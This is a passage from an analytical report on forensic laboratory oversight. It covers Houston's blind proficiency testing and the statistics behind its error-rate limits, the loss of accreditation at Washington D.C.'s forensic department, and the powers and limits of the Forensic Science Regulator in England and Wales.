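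Announced tests also cover less of the work. They usually begin when the examiner opens the package, whereas a blind case also passes through the property room, the request system, storage and any other section that has to examine the same item. In one blind drug case in Houston, a box was ticked to request fingerprint processing of the packaging. The supervisor and the analyst both missed it, and the analyst's work on the drugs made the fingerprint test impossible. An ordinary proficiency test for drug chemists would not have revealed this mistake. The centre responded by having a third person check whether the box was ticked.

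### What a clean record can show

Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the centre submitted 973 blind cases and completed 901 of them. Examiners recognised 51 as tests. Hundl and colleagues rated every completed case satisfactory.

Suppose a laboratory passes 300 blind tests without an error. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of passing all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. With a true error rate of 2 per cent, this chance is only about 0.2 per cent, so a rate that high is hard to believe. With a rate of 1 per cent, the chance is about 5 per cent. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the error rate is therefore about 1 per cent. When a laboratory makes no errors, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

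The same calculation gives very different upper limits for the Houston laboratory's sections. The case counts in the table come from Hundl and colleagues, and the upper limits use only the tests that examiners did not recognize as tests.

| Type of work | Completed | Spotted | Not spotted | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 368 | 0.8% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 253 | 1.2% |
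| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 106 | 2.8% |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 31 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 22 | 13% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 16 | 17% |
| Digital forensics | 10 | 0 | 10 | 26% |
| Audio and video | 4 | 0 | 4 | 53% |

The total of 901 includes 40 firearms "blind verifications" that the table leaves out. In these, a second examiner repeats a comparison without seeing the first examiner's conclusion, but knows it is a verification.

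The DNA section's limit of 17 per cent means that 16 clean tests are too few to rule out an error rate that high, not that the section gets 17 per cent of its cases wrong. Pooling all the sections would produce a much lower limit, but a good record on blood alcohol is little evidence of accuracy on fingerprints. The calculation also assumes that the tests are as hard as real cases and that one result does not affect another.

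The centre can also count a result as satisfactory when the examiner made a mistake or did not find the right answer. The drug case with the missed box passed because the analyst identified the drug. In one fingerprint test, an examiner could search the database, find no match and still pass, provided the computer's list of candidates did not include the right person. The zero therefore means only that no examiner reported a result that the centre judged wrong.

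Very low error rates are hard to demonstrate, even with many tests. In the presentation *Lab update and FY25*, Stout (2024) calculated that one failure in 10,000 would mean about three a year at the centre. He put the cost of a single past mistake, in the case of the wrongly convicted George Rodriguez, at about $9 million. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without an error, at least as many as all the requests the centre then received in a year.

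### Firearms and fingerprints

A later study, *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022), looked more closely at firearms, where examiners use a microscope to decide whether the same gun fired two bullets or two cartridge cases. It reported 51 blind cases completed between December 2015 and June 2021. Examiners made 570 decisions in these cases, and the researchers could check 558 of them against a known answer. Examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a match between items from the same gun.

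But they answered "inconclusive" in 225 decisions, or 40 per cent, although each had a right answer. The rate was 31 per cent when the same gun had fired both items and 74 per cent when different guns had. Bullets led to inconclusive answers more often than cartridge cases did, because a gun leaves marks on more parts of a cartridge case.

The centre does not count an inconclusive answer as an error if the marks are too poor to support a firm conclusion. Neuman and colleagues compare this to the detection limit of a chemical test, below which a chemist cannot tell whether a substance is present. Forcing examiners to choose between a match and a non-match could well produce more false matches. Neuman and colleagues also made many of the tests difficult on purpose, for instance by using two guns of the same class, so the inconclusive rate in real cases may be lower.

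Still, the inconclusive answers make the absence of false matches weaker evidence of accuracy. A false match was possible only in the 143 comparisons between items from different guns, and examiners gave a firm answer in just 37 of those. All 37 were right, but with so few answers, the upper limit on the error rate for firm answers is still about 8 per cent. The true limit is probably higher, because several comparisons often came from the same case. The high inconclusive rate also affects suspects, because an inconclusive answer avoids a false accusation but does not clear a suspect whose gun did not fire the bullet.

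For fingerprints, a follow-up study placed 376 prints in 144 blind cases over two years, according to CSAFE (2021), a forensic statistics research centre that funded the work. The researchers used software to measure the quality of each print and see whether it affected examiners' conclusions. This helps address a weakness of the earlier results, since examiners could score perfectly on clear prints and still make mistakes on smudged ones. Most of the evidence on fingerprint error rates comes from open studies, in which examiners know they are taking part.

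### Cost, realism and small laboratories

The materials for blind testing were fairly cheap, although critics often say that such testing costs too much. In 2018 the centre spent about $30,000 on supplies for blind tests, nearly all of it on blood tubes, and about $28,000 on announced tests from outside suppliers. It got drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy for almost nothing. Staff time is the larger expense. Five people in the Quality Division worked on the programme alongside other duties, and Hundl and colleagues concluded that a laboratory would need at least two people working on it full time.

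Making the fake cases realistic was harder. Examiners spotted some early fakes because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer, so quality staff began writing with their other hand. One examiner found fingerprints on a crowbar in places where nobody would hold it. Another said that a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly called the case a fake, although she had never examined that gun. By the end of 2018, examiners had spotted about 6 per cent of the completed blind cases, excluding verifications.

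Some gaps between the tests and real casework are harder to close by making the fake cases more convincing. The centre limits its fake fingerprint cases to burglaries and other non-violent crimes, because prints from violent crimes go to state and federal databases that contain the real fingerprints of its staff. The tests therefore leave out the cases in which emotional details are most likely to influence an examiner. The early DNA tests used samples from one person, which are much easier to interpret than mixtures of several people's DNA. Hundl and colleagues said they were working with statisticians to add mixtures and borderline fingerprints.

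The programme also relies on the police for the records system, officers' names and unwanted drugs that quality staff need to make convincing test cases. The laboratory is separate from the police but still needs a good working relationship with them, and a police force that disliked the results could make blind testing very difficult.

Small laboratories may be unable to support two full-time posts, and many have no separate quality division. Thompson and Casarez, in *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, acknowledged these difficulties but argued that similar programmes could work across the country, and that accreditation programmes should include rigorous blind testing. Hundl and colleagues suggested that laboratories share test materials and procedures, and start with small batches in one section, as Houston did. Ten laboratories that pooled the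 results of 30 comparable tests each would learn more about a method than any of them could alone, but the pooled result could hide one bad laboratory. *Development and Implementation of an Effective Blind Proficiency Testing Program* (Pierce and Cook, 2020) describes a programme outside Houston.

### The centre in 2025 and 2026

Independence has not eliminated delays. In 2023 the local district attorney called the waiting times "unacceptable", according to KPRC 2's *'It's a serious issue'* (2023). Stout told the board in January 2026 that the DNA backlog outside sexual assault cases had fallen by 73 per cent in 2025 and the backlog of drugs other than marijuana by 42 per cent. The firearms backlog grew. In July 2026 a typical firearms comparison took 140 days and a blood test for both alcohol and drugs took 242 days, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's website. Stout said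 firearms backlogs were a national problem, noting that a new examiner needs two years of training and that Texas had only 72 licensed examiners.

The board asked the city for $38.8 million for the year starting July 2026, an increase of 11 per cent. Stout and Castillo warned the council that with less money the backlogs would grow, the property room transfer would stop, and the centre could not support new police initiatives. The centre's *Board of Directors Public Meeting Agenda* (2026) shows that by July 2026 the board was considering a revised budget, a contract to send firearms comparisons to another county, and a forthcoming ANAB reassessment. ANAB had reassessed the centre's handling of property and evidence in December 2025 and found no nonconformances.

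The centre still runs blind tests, but on a smaller scale than it once planned. Its monthly targets totalled 71 cases in 2018, about 5 per cent of each section's casework, and 28 in spring 2026. It submitted 362 blind cases in 2025, about one for every 60 requests it handles in a year. In March and April 2026 it completed 35 blind blood alcohol tests, but its only blind tests of fingerprint comparison were two verifications. The firearms target is one fake case a month, so a full year without an error would still leave an upper limit of about 22 per cent on the error rate.

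## Washington, D.C.: an independent, accredited laboratory in dispute with prosecutors

Washington, D.C., took its crime laboratory away from the police about 18 months before Houston did. The new agency, the Department of Forensic Sciences (DFS), had outside scientific advisers and gained accreditation within about a year. It lost its accreditation for DNA work in 2015 and for all forensic work in 2021. In both cases prosecutors, the laboratory's main customers, exposed the problems by hiring experts to check its results.

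### A new agency with old staff

The D.C. Council created the Department of Forensic Sciences (DFS) in 2011, partly in response to the National Academies' report. The law required the laboratory to be accredited and set up two bodies to oversee it. The Science Advisory Board, made up of nine scientists from outside the department, would review its methods and any allegations of error. The Stakeholder Council included the police chief, prosecutors, public defenders and others who dealt with the laboratory's work. The *DC Department of Forensic Sciences Laboratory Assessment Report* (2021) describes this history. It was written by SNA International, a consulting firm that the city hired in 2021 to find out what had gone wrong at the laboratory.

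DFS opened in October 2012. Many of its staff came from the police laboratory, and nobody formally checked their skills. But a contractor tested 11 of the fingerprint examiners around the time of the move, and only two passed. SNA International found no sign that DFS had acted on the results. It had to get the letter reporting them from the contractor. Eleven months after the date of that letter, DFS gained accreditation for fingerprint and other work.

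The first public failure concerned DNA. In 2014 the US Attorney's Office, which prosecutes most serious adult crime in the District, hired the geneticist Bruce Budowle to do calculations for a trial. He worried about how DFS interpreted mixtures of several people's DNA. The office assembled a panel of experts and in January 2015 stopped sending DNA cases to the laboratory. Mayor Muriel Bowser ordered a separate audit by ANAB, the accreditation body. The panel's audit and ANAB's found similar deficiencies, according to the D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences' *Mayor Bowser Orders Corrective Actions*. ANAB's *NCR Summary* includes a finding that the laboratory had not followed its own procedure for handling the prosecutors' complaint.

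ANAB suspended accreditation for DNA work in April 2015. The laboratory's director, Max Houck, told the Associated Press (2015) that it had passed an audit by the same body a year earlier. Just ten weeks before the suspension, ANAB had issued the laboratory a new certificate that covered DNA. Houck left, and Jenifer Smith replaced him. ANAB restored the accreditation in February 2016, after the analysts retrained. SNA International later called the episode a missed opportunity because the laboratory looked for causes only within the DNA unit. A wider search might have uncovered the problems in the fingerprint and firearms units.

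### Two cartridge cases and a changed report

Firearms examiners who compare two cartridge cases can report an identification (the same gun fired both), an elimination (different guns fired them) or an inconclusive result. In 2015, DFS received cartridge cases from two killings in Washington, and the national ballistics database flagged one from each scene as a possible match. The result became important in the murder prosecution of Rondell McLeod.

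SNA International reconstructed the sequence of examinations:

| Date | Who examined the evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | A DFS examiner, then a second who reviewed the work | Same gun |
| August 2017 | A third DFS examiner, after the first had left, then a fourth who reviewed the work | Same gun |
| January 2020 | An outside examiner hired by federal prosecutors | Different guns |
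| February 2020 | A second outside examiner and a verifier, who had not received one of the two disputed cases | Different guns |
| 30 April 2020 | Two more DFS examiners | Different guns |
| 1 May 2020 | A seventh DFS examiner | Same gun |
| 1 May 2020 | The fourth DFS examiner again, using photographs | Inconclusive |
| 27 May 2020 | No new examination; DFS issued a report on the 30 April comparison | Inconclusive |
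| June 2020 | The second outside examiner and the verifier, now with both disputed cases | Different guns |

Four DFS examiners agreed before any outsider looked at the evidence, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. One examiner told SNA International that reviewers could see the first examiner's conclusion in the laboratory's software before reaching their own. The file also contained a mislabelled photograph from an unrelated case.

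After the outside examiners disagreed, DFS ordered its own re-examination. By early May, five of its examiners had at some point declared an identification and two an elimination. Managers in the firearms unit settled on "inconclusive". Some staff called this a middle ground. Another reason they gave was that, without the gun, examiners could not tell whether the differences came from the ammunition or from the way the gun had moved.

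SNA International rejected both reasons. An inconclusive result is meant for poor marks, and disagreement among colleagues does not affect the quality of the marks. SNA's experts thought the marks were clear. When a gun fires, the base of the cartridge case presses against a part called the breech face, which leaves an impression on it. The impressions on the two cases differed in features that come from a gun's design, so the experts concluded that different guns had fired them.

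The way the result was changed was more serious than the technical mistake. The fourth examiner had declared an identification in 2017, then changed it to inconclusive after meeting two colleagues, one of them the unit's manager. According to SNA International, the manager reportedly told the examiner to change it. The result from the two examiners who had found an elimination on 30 April was also reported as inconclusive.

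### Results that prosecutors did not receive

In April 2021 Karl Racine, the District's Attorney General, whose office prosecutes juveniles and some adults, told the D.C. Council that DFS had not disclosed the 30 April result to federal prosecutors (Racine, 2021, *Statement of Karl A. Racine, Attorney General for the District of Columbia*). The prosecutors learned of it only when a judge ordered the laboratory to hand over documents. Racine alleged that managers had ordered the extra tests and then decided to conceal them. He also quoted a former employee who called the practice "answer shopping".

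The 30 April result mattered to McLeod because it undermined the claim that one gun linked the two killings. Prosecutors have a constitutional duty to give the defence evidence that favours the defendant, but they cannot pass on results they do not know about. Even with an honest inconclusive report, McLeod's lawyers would not have known that the laboratory's own examiners had reached opposite conclusions. A court could weigh that disagreement only if the laboratory disclosed every examination, including those whose conclusions it did not adopt. SNA International recommended that the law list the records DFS must disclose, and that staff check every internal report of an error for information that the defence should receive.

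The laboratory's own review of the complaint had recommended no further action, according to the D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences' *Addendum Report of Complaint Inquiry Review*.

In April 2020 the two prosecutors' offices had stopped relying on the firearms unit and announced an audit. The auditors were Budowle; James Carroll, a crime laboratory manager from Los Angeles County who was also an ANAB assessor; and Todd Weller, a firearms specialist. DFS refused to take part and would not let them into the laboratory, so they worked from documents and outside re-examinations. Besides the McLeod case, they found five in which outside examiners had contradicted the unit and appeared to be right. Criminal Legal News' *Audit of D.C. Forensics Lab Reveals History of Botched Forensic Analyses* puts the number of cases audited at 60, so outside examiners had contradicted the unit in about a tenth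 of them.

In their final report, dated 18 March 2021, the auditors said they had no confidence in the unit's results and that the unit should stop casework at once. They added that the managers' conduct cast doubt on the whole laboratory.

### Withdrawing an accreditation

In July 2020, during the dispute, ANAB sent assessors to the firearms unit at DFS's request, partly to check whether staff were competent, according to the D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences' *SAB WebEx Board Meeting Minutes* (2021). A routine assessment of the laboratory followed in August. On 1 October, ANAB (2020) issued a new certificate that still included firearms.

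Six months later ANAB reversed its position. On 2 April 2021, two weeks after the prosecutors' audit, Pamela Sale, ANAB's vice president for forensics, wrote to Smith. In her letter, *Immediate Suspension of the Department of Forensic Sciences' ANAB Accreditation* (Sale, 2021), she said ANAB had "credible evidence" that the laboratory had deliberately concealed information from ANAB's assessors and engaged in fraudulent behaviour. She cited the audit report and its source materials, along with ANAB's own records from 2020.

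A suspension normally gives a laboratory time to correct its faults. But ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, requires them to start withdrawing accreditation when there is evidence of fraud or deliberate concealment. The suspension therefore took effect immediately, with withdrawal to follow after 30 days. DFS had seven days to tell its customers and could appeal. A city official said DFS would appeal, according to Forensic Magazine's *ANAB Suspends DC Crime Lab’s Accreditation* (2021), but the withdrawal went ahead on 2 May, and Smith resigned.

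ANAB withdrew accreditation from all five forensic units, not just firearms. This makes sense if the problem is dishonest management, since assessors depend on what managers show them. But it also stopped work that seems to have been sound. SNA International later reviewed 23 DNA case files and 26 drug case files, and found that staff in both units had followed proper procedures.

Racine said the accreditation process would not have uncovered this kind of misconduct because "it is not designed to". That is a reasonable excuse for missing a result that managers had hidden, but it doesn't explain why ANAB missed a gap in the firearms unit's written training curriculum. SNA's experts read the curriculum and found no practical exercises in which trainees compared bullets or cartridge cases known to come from different guns. Without such practice, an examiner may not learn how similar the marks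 from two guns can look. ANAB's assessors had visited the unit less than a year before.

### What the outside review found

SNA's 13 experts worked from June to September 2021, read about 20,000 documents and interviewed 49 people. They examined the McLeod evidence before meeting the prosecutors' auditors and reached the same conclusion as the auditors. Their separate examination matters because Weller, one of the auditors, had already taken a side in the dispute when he verified the outside examiner's elimination in 2020.

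Some of the worst findings concerned fingerprints. Before comparing a print, an examiner decides whether it is clear enough to be useful. In December 2020, DFS discovered that its examiners were misusing their imaging software, and it sent 45 cases to a contractor for review. The contractor found that examiners had misjudged the usefulness of prints in 42 of them. In one case, DFS had judged two of nine prints useful and identified nobody. The contractor judged eight useful and matched seven of them to one person. DFS chose these cases because it already suspected a problem, so the error rate across all its work may have been lower. But SNA's experts checked four more cases and found the same fault in each.

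Yet every fingerprint examiner had passed the proficiency tests between March 2019 and October 2021. SNA International took this as evidence that they could compare prints accurately. Their errors came at an earlier step, when they discarded usable prints. A proficiency test with only clear prints would not reveal these errors.

The laboratory's paperwork also hid its problems by giving, in SNA's words, "the appearance that operations were in compliance". Most of the quality staff whose CVs SNA read had backgrounds in public health or clinical laboratories, and none listed specific expertise in forensic accreditation.

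SNA also had a financial interest. The city was paying for SNA's report, and SNA had won a separate contract in April 2021 to upgrade the laboratory's case-tracking software. It disclosed that contract in the passage that recommended further work on the software.

### Was the laboratory too independent?

According to Racine, DFS managers described the dispute as an attempt by prosecutors to influence test results and as a personality conflict with one federal prosecutor, and they repeatedly pointed to the laboratory's ANAB accreditation. Criminal Legal News' *D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences Firearms Examination Unit Under Fire* reports that Smith invoked the independence that the law had given the laboratory. The 2009 reformers had wanted to protect laboratories from this kind of pressure from a powerful customer unhappy with a result.

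There were some grounds for suspecting the prosecutors' motives. Washington City Paper reported that in September 2019 a court ruled against Michael Ambrosino, who managed forensic evidence cases for the US Attorney's Office. He had wanted a contractor who worked for DFS to testify that a gun matched cartridge cases from a killing, and the defence objected. The following month the Justice Department demanded the firearms unit's documents. The timing may be a coincidence, but the prosecutors also chose the auditors, two of whom had already criticised the laboratory's work.

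The McLeod case does not fit this defence well. A customer seeking convictions would have welcomed the first four examiners' conclusion, since it tied the two killings together. The prosecutors instead paid for evidence that helped the defendant. They had other reasons to complain about DFS, such as wanting to avoid collapsed trials and get results faster. But SNA's experts, whom they had not chosen, agreed with the prosecutors about the cartridge cases.

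A more lasting worry is that prosecutors decide which results to recheck. They have less reason to pay to recheck an unchallenged result that supports their case, and few defendants can afford a second examiner. Prosecutors, as the laboratory's customer, caught serious errors in Washington, but their checks are no substitute for rechecking a random selection of cases.

SNA International thought DFS managers had misunderstood independence as freedom to act without regard to their customers, and called the laboratory "independent to a fault". The laboratory had even left its largest customer, the US Attorney's Office, out of its latest customer surveys. A year later, the District's auditor described the laboratory the opposite way in *D.C. Forensics Lab Fails to Achieve Independence* (Office of the D.C. Auditor, 2022), which noted that the Science Advisory Board was meant to oversee the laboratory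 and also support its independence.

The board's weakness helps reconcile the two descriptions. Its members asked several times for case files, and DFS refused. For years, its meetings had consisted largely of slideshows about the laboratory's achievements, and one person told SNA that the board was a "paper tiger". DFS was therefore independent of the police, but it had no strong outside scientific body that could hear its appeals when prosecutors attacked its work or overrule its managers when the prosecutors were right.

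The board's weakness also undermines another argument for the defence. Fox 5 DC's *DC's crime lab regains accreditations* lists the prosecutors' decision to act outside the oversight structure set by law among the causes of the 2021 loss of accreditation. The board asked the deputy mayor in November 2020 for the prosecutors' documents about the firearms unit, but it never received any case files on the misidentifications, so prosecutors could not have relied on it to review the evidence.

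The mayor's office also helped decide how much outsiders could see. In the DNA dispute, it had let the prosecutors' experts visit the laboratory for two days and interview analysts. Racine contrasted this with the firearms dispute, in which the auditors never entered the laboratory.

### Reform and a slow return

The D.C. Council responded with the *Restoring Trust and Credibility to Forensic Sciences Amendment Act of 2022*. The act turned the advisory board into a Science Advisory and Review Board with access to all the laboratory's records. It also created a procedure for bringing complaints and alleged errors to the board, and required publication of the board's reports and correspondence. Parts of the act depended on funding, since LegiScan's *DC B24-0838* marks the bill as subject to appropriations.

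A D.C. Council committee draft would also have let the Stakeholder Council, which includes the police chief and the prosecutors, formally recommend that the mayor dismiss the laboratory's director. In *Amendment #2*, D.C. Council chairman Mendelson (2022) proposed deleting this power, arguing that the Stakeholder Council was meant to be a forum for the laboratory's clients. A director who could lose the job over a complaint from prosecutors would have had little of the independence that the 2011 law promised.

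SNA and the prosecutors' auditors also disagreed about who should run DFS. SNA suggested that its head could have a degree in law or business, with a forensic scientist as deputy. The auditors objected in *Audit Team Review of SNA Report* (2022) that the head would often have to settle scientific disputes.

Accreditation took much longer to regain than the city had hoped. At the end of 2021, officials aimed to regain it for the DNA and drug units in spring 2022, according to WTOP (2021), and SNA had thought the corrections would take only weeks. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2023) is dated 22 December 2023. The department's head told the Council that the assessors had found nothing to correct in either unit, according to WTOP's *Cleared to process some evidence again, DC crime lab faces big backlog* (2024). The fingerprint unit followed in January 2025, according to WTOP's *Another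 unit of DC’s long-troubled crime lab has been cleared to work* (2025). In the meantime, the District had to send evidence to outside laboratories.

The firearms unit, where the 2021 crisis began, has been the hardest to restore. Fox 5 DC described the laboratory as "fully accredited", but the accreditation probably did not cover firearms comparison. The D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences' *Fiscal Year 2025 Performance Accountability Report* still lists rebuilding the firearms unit as an initiative, along with reducing the laboratory's reliance on outside contractors.

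A new accreditation does not correct the laboratory's past reports. SNA recommended that outside examiners recheck the firearms and fingerprint units' work back to the laboratory's opening. Those two units issued more than 15,000 reports in 2020. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General warned in *OAG Testimony on B24-0838* that the laboratory's failures may have led to wrongful convictions, and that finding and correcting the errors would cost millions of dollars.

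## England and Wales: accredited private laboratories and a regulator with legal powers

In Washington, serious errors were discovered because prosecutors paid outsiders to check the laboratory's results. England and Wales have a public official, the Forensic Science Regulator, who can investigate laboratories, whether they are police units or private companies. The post is nearly 20 years old, but it had no legal powers until Parliament passed the Forensic Science Regulator Act in 2021. By then the market that replaced the state laboratory was in serious trouble.

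### From a state laboratory to a market

The state-owned Forensic Science Service did much of the police's scientific work until the government closed it in 2012. Police forces now buy tests from private companies or do them in their own units. Lord Hanson, policing minister in 2009 and 2010, said he had rejected a proposal to privatise the work, but the next government went ahead with it (Hansard, *National Police Service Debate*, 2026).

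Nearly all the money still comes through the police. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, funds each of the 43 forces, and each force decides how much to spend on forensics. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the total is about £550 million a year, of which about £90 million goes to private companies (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). She admitted that the Home Office does not have exact figures. In written evidence the same month, the Forensic Science Regulator estimated that the police do three quarters of forensic work and that one company does 90 per cent of the rest. Jones put the share of that company, Eurofins, at 80 per cent.

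Private laboratories therefore sell to customers who are also their competitors. If prices rise, a chief constable can set up a police unit instead, without anyone else's approval. The regulator described companies as having thin margins, little or no outside investment and very little money for research.

Competition has also left few suppliers. Eurofins bought LGC's forensic division in 2017, as one of its former staff told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee. Eurofins later absorbed Cellmark. The forensic scientist Angela Gallop told the committee that three of the four main suppliers had run into severe problems. She counted at least six major market and quality failures since 2017 in which the Home Office had to intervene. Other witnesses warned that the market would not support specialist work such as comparing fibres.

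The private laboratories are legally separate from the police, as American reformers had wanted public laboratories to be, but they depend on the police for most of their income.

### Randox and the altered quality checks

Randox Testing Services was one of six companies that drug-tested samples for police forces in England and Wales, according to Police Professional's *Forensic test firm suspends lab services as 6,000 ‘manipulated’ toxicology reports retested*. The company's methods were accredited.

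A toxicology laboratory runs suspects' samples in batches, together with control samples of known drug concentration. If the instrument misreads the controls, staff should reject the batch and run it again. Someone who alters the control readings can make a failed batch appear to pass without changing any suspect's result. The suspects' results may still be correct, but the laboratory no longer has good evidence that they are.

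Randox says that in January 2017 it investigated an anomaly in a report, found that someone had manipulated quality-control data, and told the police, the accreditation body and the regulator. The case concerned drug-driving, according to the National Police Chiefs’ Council's *Coordinated police operation underway to retest manipulated forensic tests from Randox* (2017). The police first thought the problem could affect more than 6,000 samples. By November, the Council (2017) had identified more than 10,000 cases in 42 force areas. Three quarters were traffic offences such as drug-driving, and the others included violent crimes, sexual offences and unexplained deaths.

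By late 2018, laboratories had re-analysed 2,700 cases, according to Chemistry World (2018). Courts had overturned more than 40 drug-driving convictions, and the police had dropped more than 50 investigations. That is about one overturned conviction or dropped investigation for every 30 cases re-analysed. This ratio is not an error rate, because experts retested the most urgent cases first and a case can also fail because too little of the sample remains to retest.

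The problem may have begun at an earlier company, Trimega. According to Chemistry World's *Thousands of criminal cases may have to be revisited*, the people police arrested had worked for Trimega, which tested samples for the family courts and later sold equipment to Randox. The Northern Ireland Department of Justice's *Toxicology tests in court proceedings* treats all Trimega tests from 2010 to 2014, and most Randox drug tests from 2013 to 2017, as potentially unreliable.

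No court has decided who altered the data. In November 2024, Greater Manchester Police dropped its case against seven suspects, citing an "unprecedented mass of materials" and a lack of money to analyse them, according to *Regulator's notification 07-2024* (Forensic Science Regulator, 2024).

Randox said that the accreditation body had missed the manipulation in numerous audits, and that other forensic companies and defence experts had missed it too. Assessors probably missed it because they see only a sample of a laboratory's records, and a competently altered record looks like a genuine one. Watching staff would not help much either, since they would be unlikely to falsify data in front of an assessor. Even Houston's blind tests might not have detected it, because they check the final answer, and a batch with bad controls can still give the right one. Comparing the instrument's original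 data files with the figures in the laboratory's reports would be a better check.

Accredited laboratories can also fail without anyone being dishonest. Gary Pugh, regulator from 2021 to 2025, said his largest case involved a drug-driving laboratory, run by Synlab, that was fully accredited and appeared to comply with his code. Its failure undid about 1,700 prosecutions, according to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025). The Forensic Science Regulator's *Lessons learnt review* praised Synlab's senior managers for their openness. Pugh thought the company had not realised how closely the courts would scrutinise its results.

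A less serious error occurred in 2024 at Key Forensic Services, which for three months used the same batch of reference material both to calibrate its instruments and to check them. If the batch had been 10 per cent too strong, the calibration would have been wrong and the check would still have passed. An independent review found that the batch was sound and the results were valid, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report* (2026). The regulator then changed the rules to require separate batches.

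### From persuasion to legal powers

When Randox reported the manipulation in 2017, the regulator could set standards and ask laboratories to follow them, but had no statutory power to investigate or enforce. Its position was much like that of the AI Security Institute, which relies on developers' cooperation. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic science and the criminal justice system* (2019) called for the regulator to be given statutory powers urgently.

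The 2021 Act gave the regulator legal powers in stages. The regulator could demand information from July 2022 and issue compliance notices from October 2023, when a statutory code of practice also took effect. The code defines 51 kinds of forensic work and at first applied to 34 of them. Laboratories must validate their methods, show that staff are competent, document their procedures and name a senior person who is accountable for compliance. For many kinds of work, they must also be accredited.

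Experts must also declare in their reports for court whether they have complied with the code. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Declarations of compliance and non-compliance with the code of practice* words this as a declaration "to the best of my knowledge and belief". Experts who have not complied must explain what they have done to control the risk. The court may still admit their evidence, but the other side can use the breach to challenge it. Pugh said that lawyers had made few such challenges so far, partly because of court backlogs. The declaration is also a limited safeguard because an expert who did not know that a colleague had altered data could honestly sign it.

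The regulator can take enforcement action only if he believes that a laboratory's work creates a substantial risk to an investigation or a court case. Breaking the code is not enough on its own. He can then require information and, if necessary, issue a compliance notice, which orders the laboratory to deal with the risk. In the year to July 2025 he issued five demands for information to four parties, but he had still not issued a compliance notice.

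He had nevertheless changed what laboratories did, as his largest current investigation shows. In October 2023 he learned of poor results in proficiency tests for estimating a vehicle's speed from video. He traced 48 police and commercial organisations that did this work, none of which had the required accreditation. When he wrote to them about the risks, 15 police organisations stopped at once, and he told them to review their past cases. He also published a detailed warning to the courts. Much of the work then moved to other forces and private companies, so his successor, Marc Bailey, had to investigate them too.

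The regulator does not have the resources to do this often. In 2024–25 the office had ten full-time posts and a budget of about £945,000. In the year to July 2025 it received 183 reports of possible quality problems, 77 per cent of them from the organisations responsible, and 149 were still open when the year ended. Bailey told the Lords committee in December 2025 that he now had a team of 14 but still needed more resources. He also wanted a formal power to inspect, which UKAS holds for now, and penalties that rise with a company's size so that large companies could not ignore them.

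The regulator's staff are Home Office employees, and the Home Office is also responsible for the police, who run many of the laboratories. Pugh had run the Metropolitan Police's forensic services for 17 years. An agreement meant to define the regulator's relationship with the Home Office was still unpublished in December 2025.

### How many laboratories comply

The regulator's latest survey covers the year to July 2025. For each kind of work, it estimates the share of cases that laboratories handled in line with the code:

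| Share of cases that complied | Kinds of work, 2023 | Kinds of work, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 12 | 13 |
| 75–89% | 10 | 6 |
| 50–74% | 5 | 7 |
| 25–49% | 3 | 4 |
| Below 25% | 4 | 3 |

DNA analysis and fingerprint comparison were in the group with the highest compliance. Compliance was 40 per cent for examining crime scenes, 33 per cent for extracting data from phones and other devices, and 19 per cent for specialist video work. The lowest figure, 2 per cent for technical audio work, is misleading because the regulator also accepts a police framework in place of accreditation.

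The two surveys are hard to compare. In 2023 a failure in one part of a task counted against the whole task, whereas the 2025 survey counted each part separately. That change alone could explain much of the rise in compliance for device work from 19 to 33 per cent. Laboratories also report their own compliance, and only 80 of the 136 organisations on the survey system replied. If the others comply less often, the true figures are worse. Similarly, measured compliance had fallen when Pugh asked police forces to account for every unit that did digital work, because the count then included units he had not known about.

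The regulator decided that the rules for crime scenes were partly at fault. Pugh said the code had treated a crime scene as if it were a laboratory. Assessors had also inspected all 149 sites that send out crime scene investigators, even when a force used the same procedures at all of its sites. Pugh suspended the accreditation requirement and planned to restore it in April 2027, but his successor suspended that deadline too in June 2026, according to *Regulator's notification 01-2026* (Forensic Science Regulator, 2026).

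### Does accreditation favour large companies?

*Forensic Science in England and Wales* (2025) made the harshest criticism of accreditation, calling the process "over-engineered", disproportionate and destabilising for the market. The report came from the Westminster Commission on Forensic Science, an inquiry that a cross-party group of parliamentarians set up and Gallop co-chaired. The chair of the Lords committee read out the criticism at the December 2025 hearing.

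Matt Gantley, the chief executive of UKAS, replied that the smallest laboratories need about five days of assessment a year, which cost around £6,000, and that the most common bill is about £20,000 for 15 days. UKAS makes no profit for shareholders, and it charges everyone the same rate because it cannot subsidise one competitor against another. Gantley also said that a laboratory with a bureaucratic quality system had chosen to make it that way.

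But the same rates burden small providers more than large ones. A fee of £6,000 would take a tenth of the income of a sole practitioner who earned £60,000, but a negligible share of Eurofins's. The fee also excludes the time staff spend validating methods and writing procedures, work that a large company can spread over thousands of cases. Pugh once counted 59 organisations that were each validating methods and developing competence tests independently.

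Bailey said he saw no sign that large companies had captured the regulator, although he noted that the two largest were very happy with the quality system. They could benefit from it without influencing anyone, because fixed costs hurt small rivals more. The size of that disadvantage is unknown. Bailey called many of the complaints anecdotal and had only begun to collect evidence on the burden.

He and UKAS were trying to make compliance easier through free training and milestones towards full accreditation. Sole practitioners can use peer review to have their work checked independently. The code does not yet apply to experts who review the prosecution's evidence, mostly for the defence, because the regulator fears that new requirements could put them out of business. Many are sole traders who depend on legal aid. Pugh called defence experts one of his key sources of information about unreliable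 work. If they stopped doing this work because of the cost of compliance, the system would lose one of its best ways of finding errors in accredited laboratories.

### Plans for a national service

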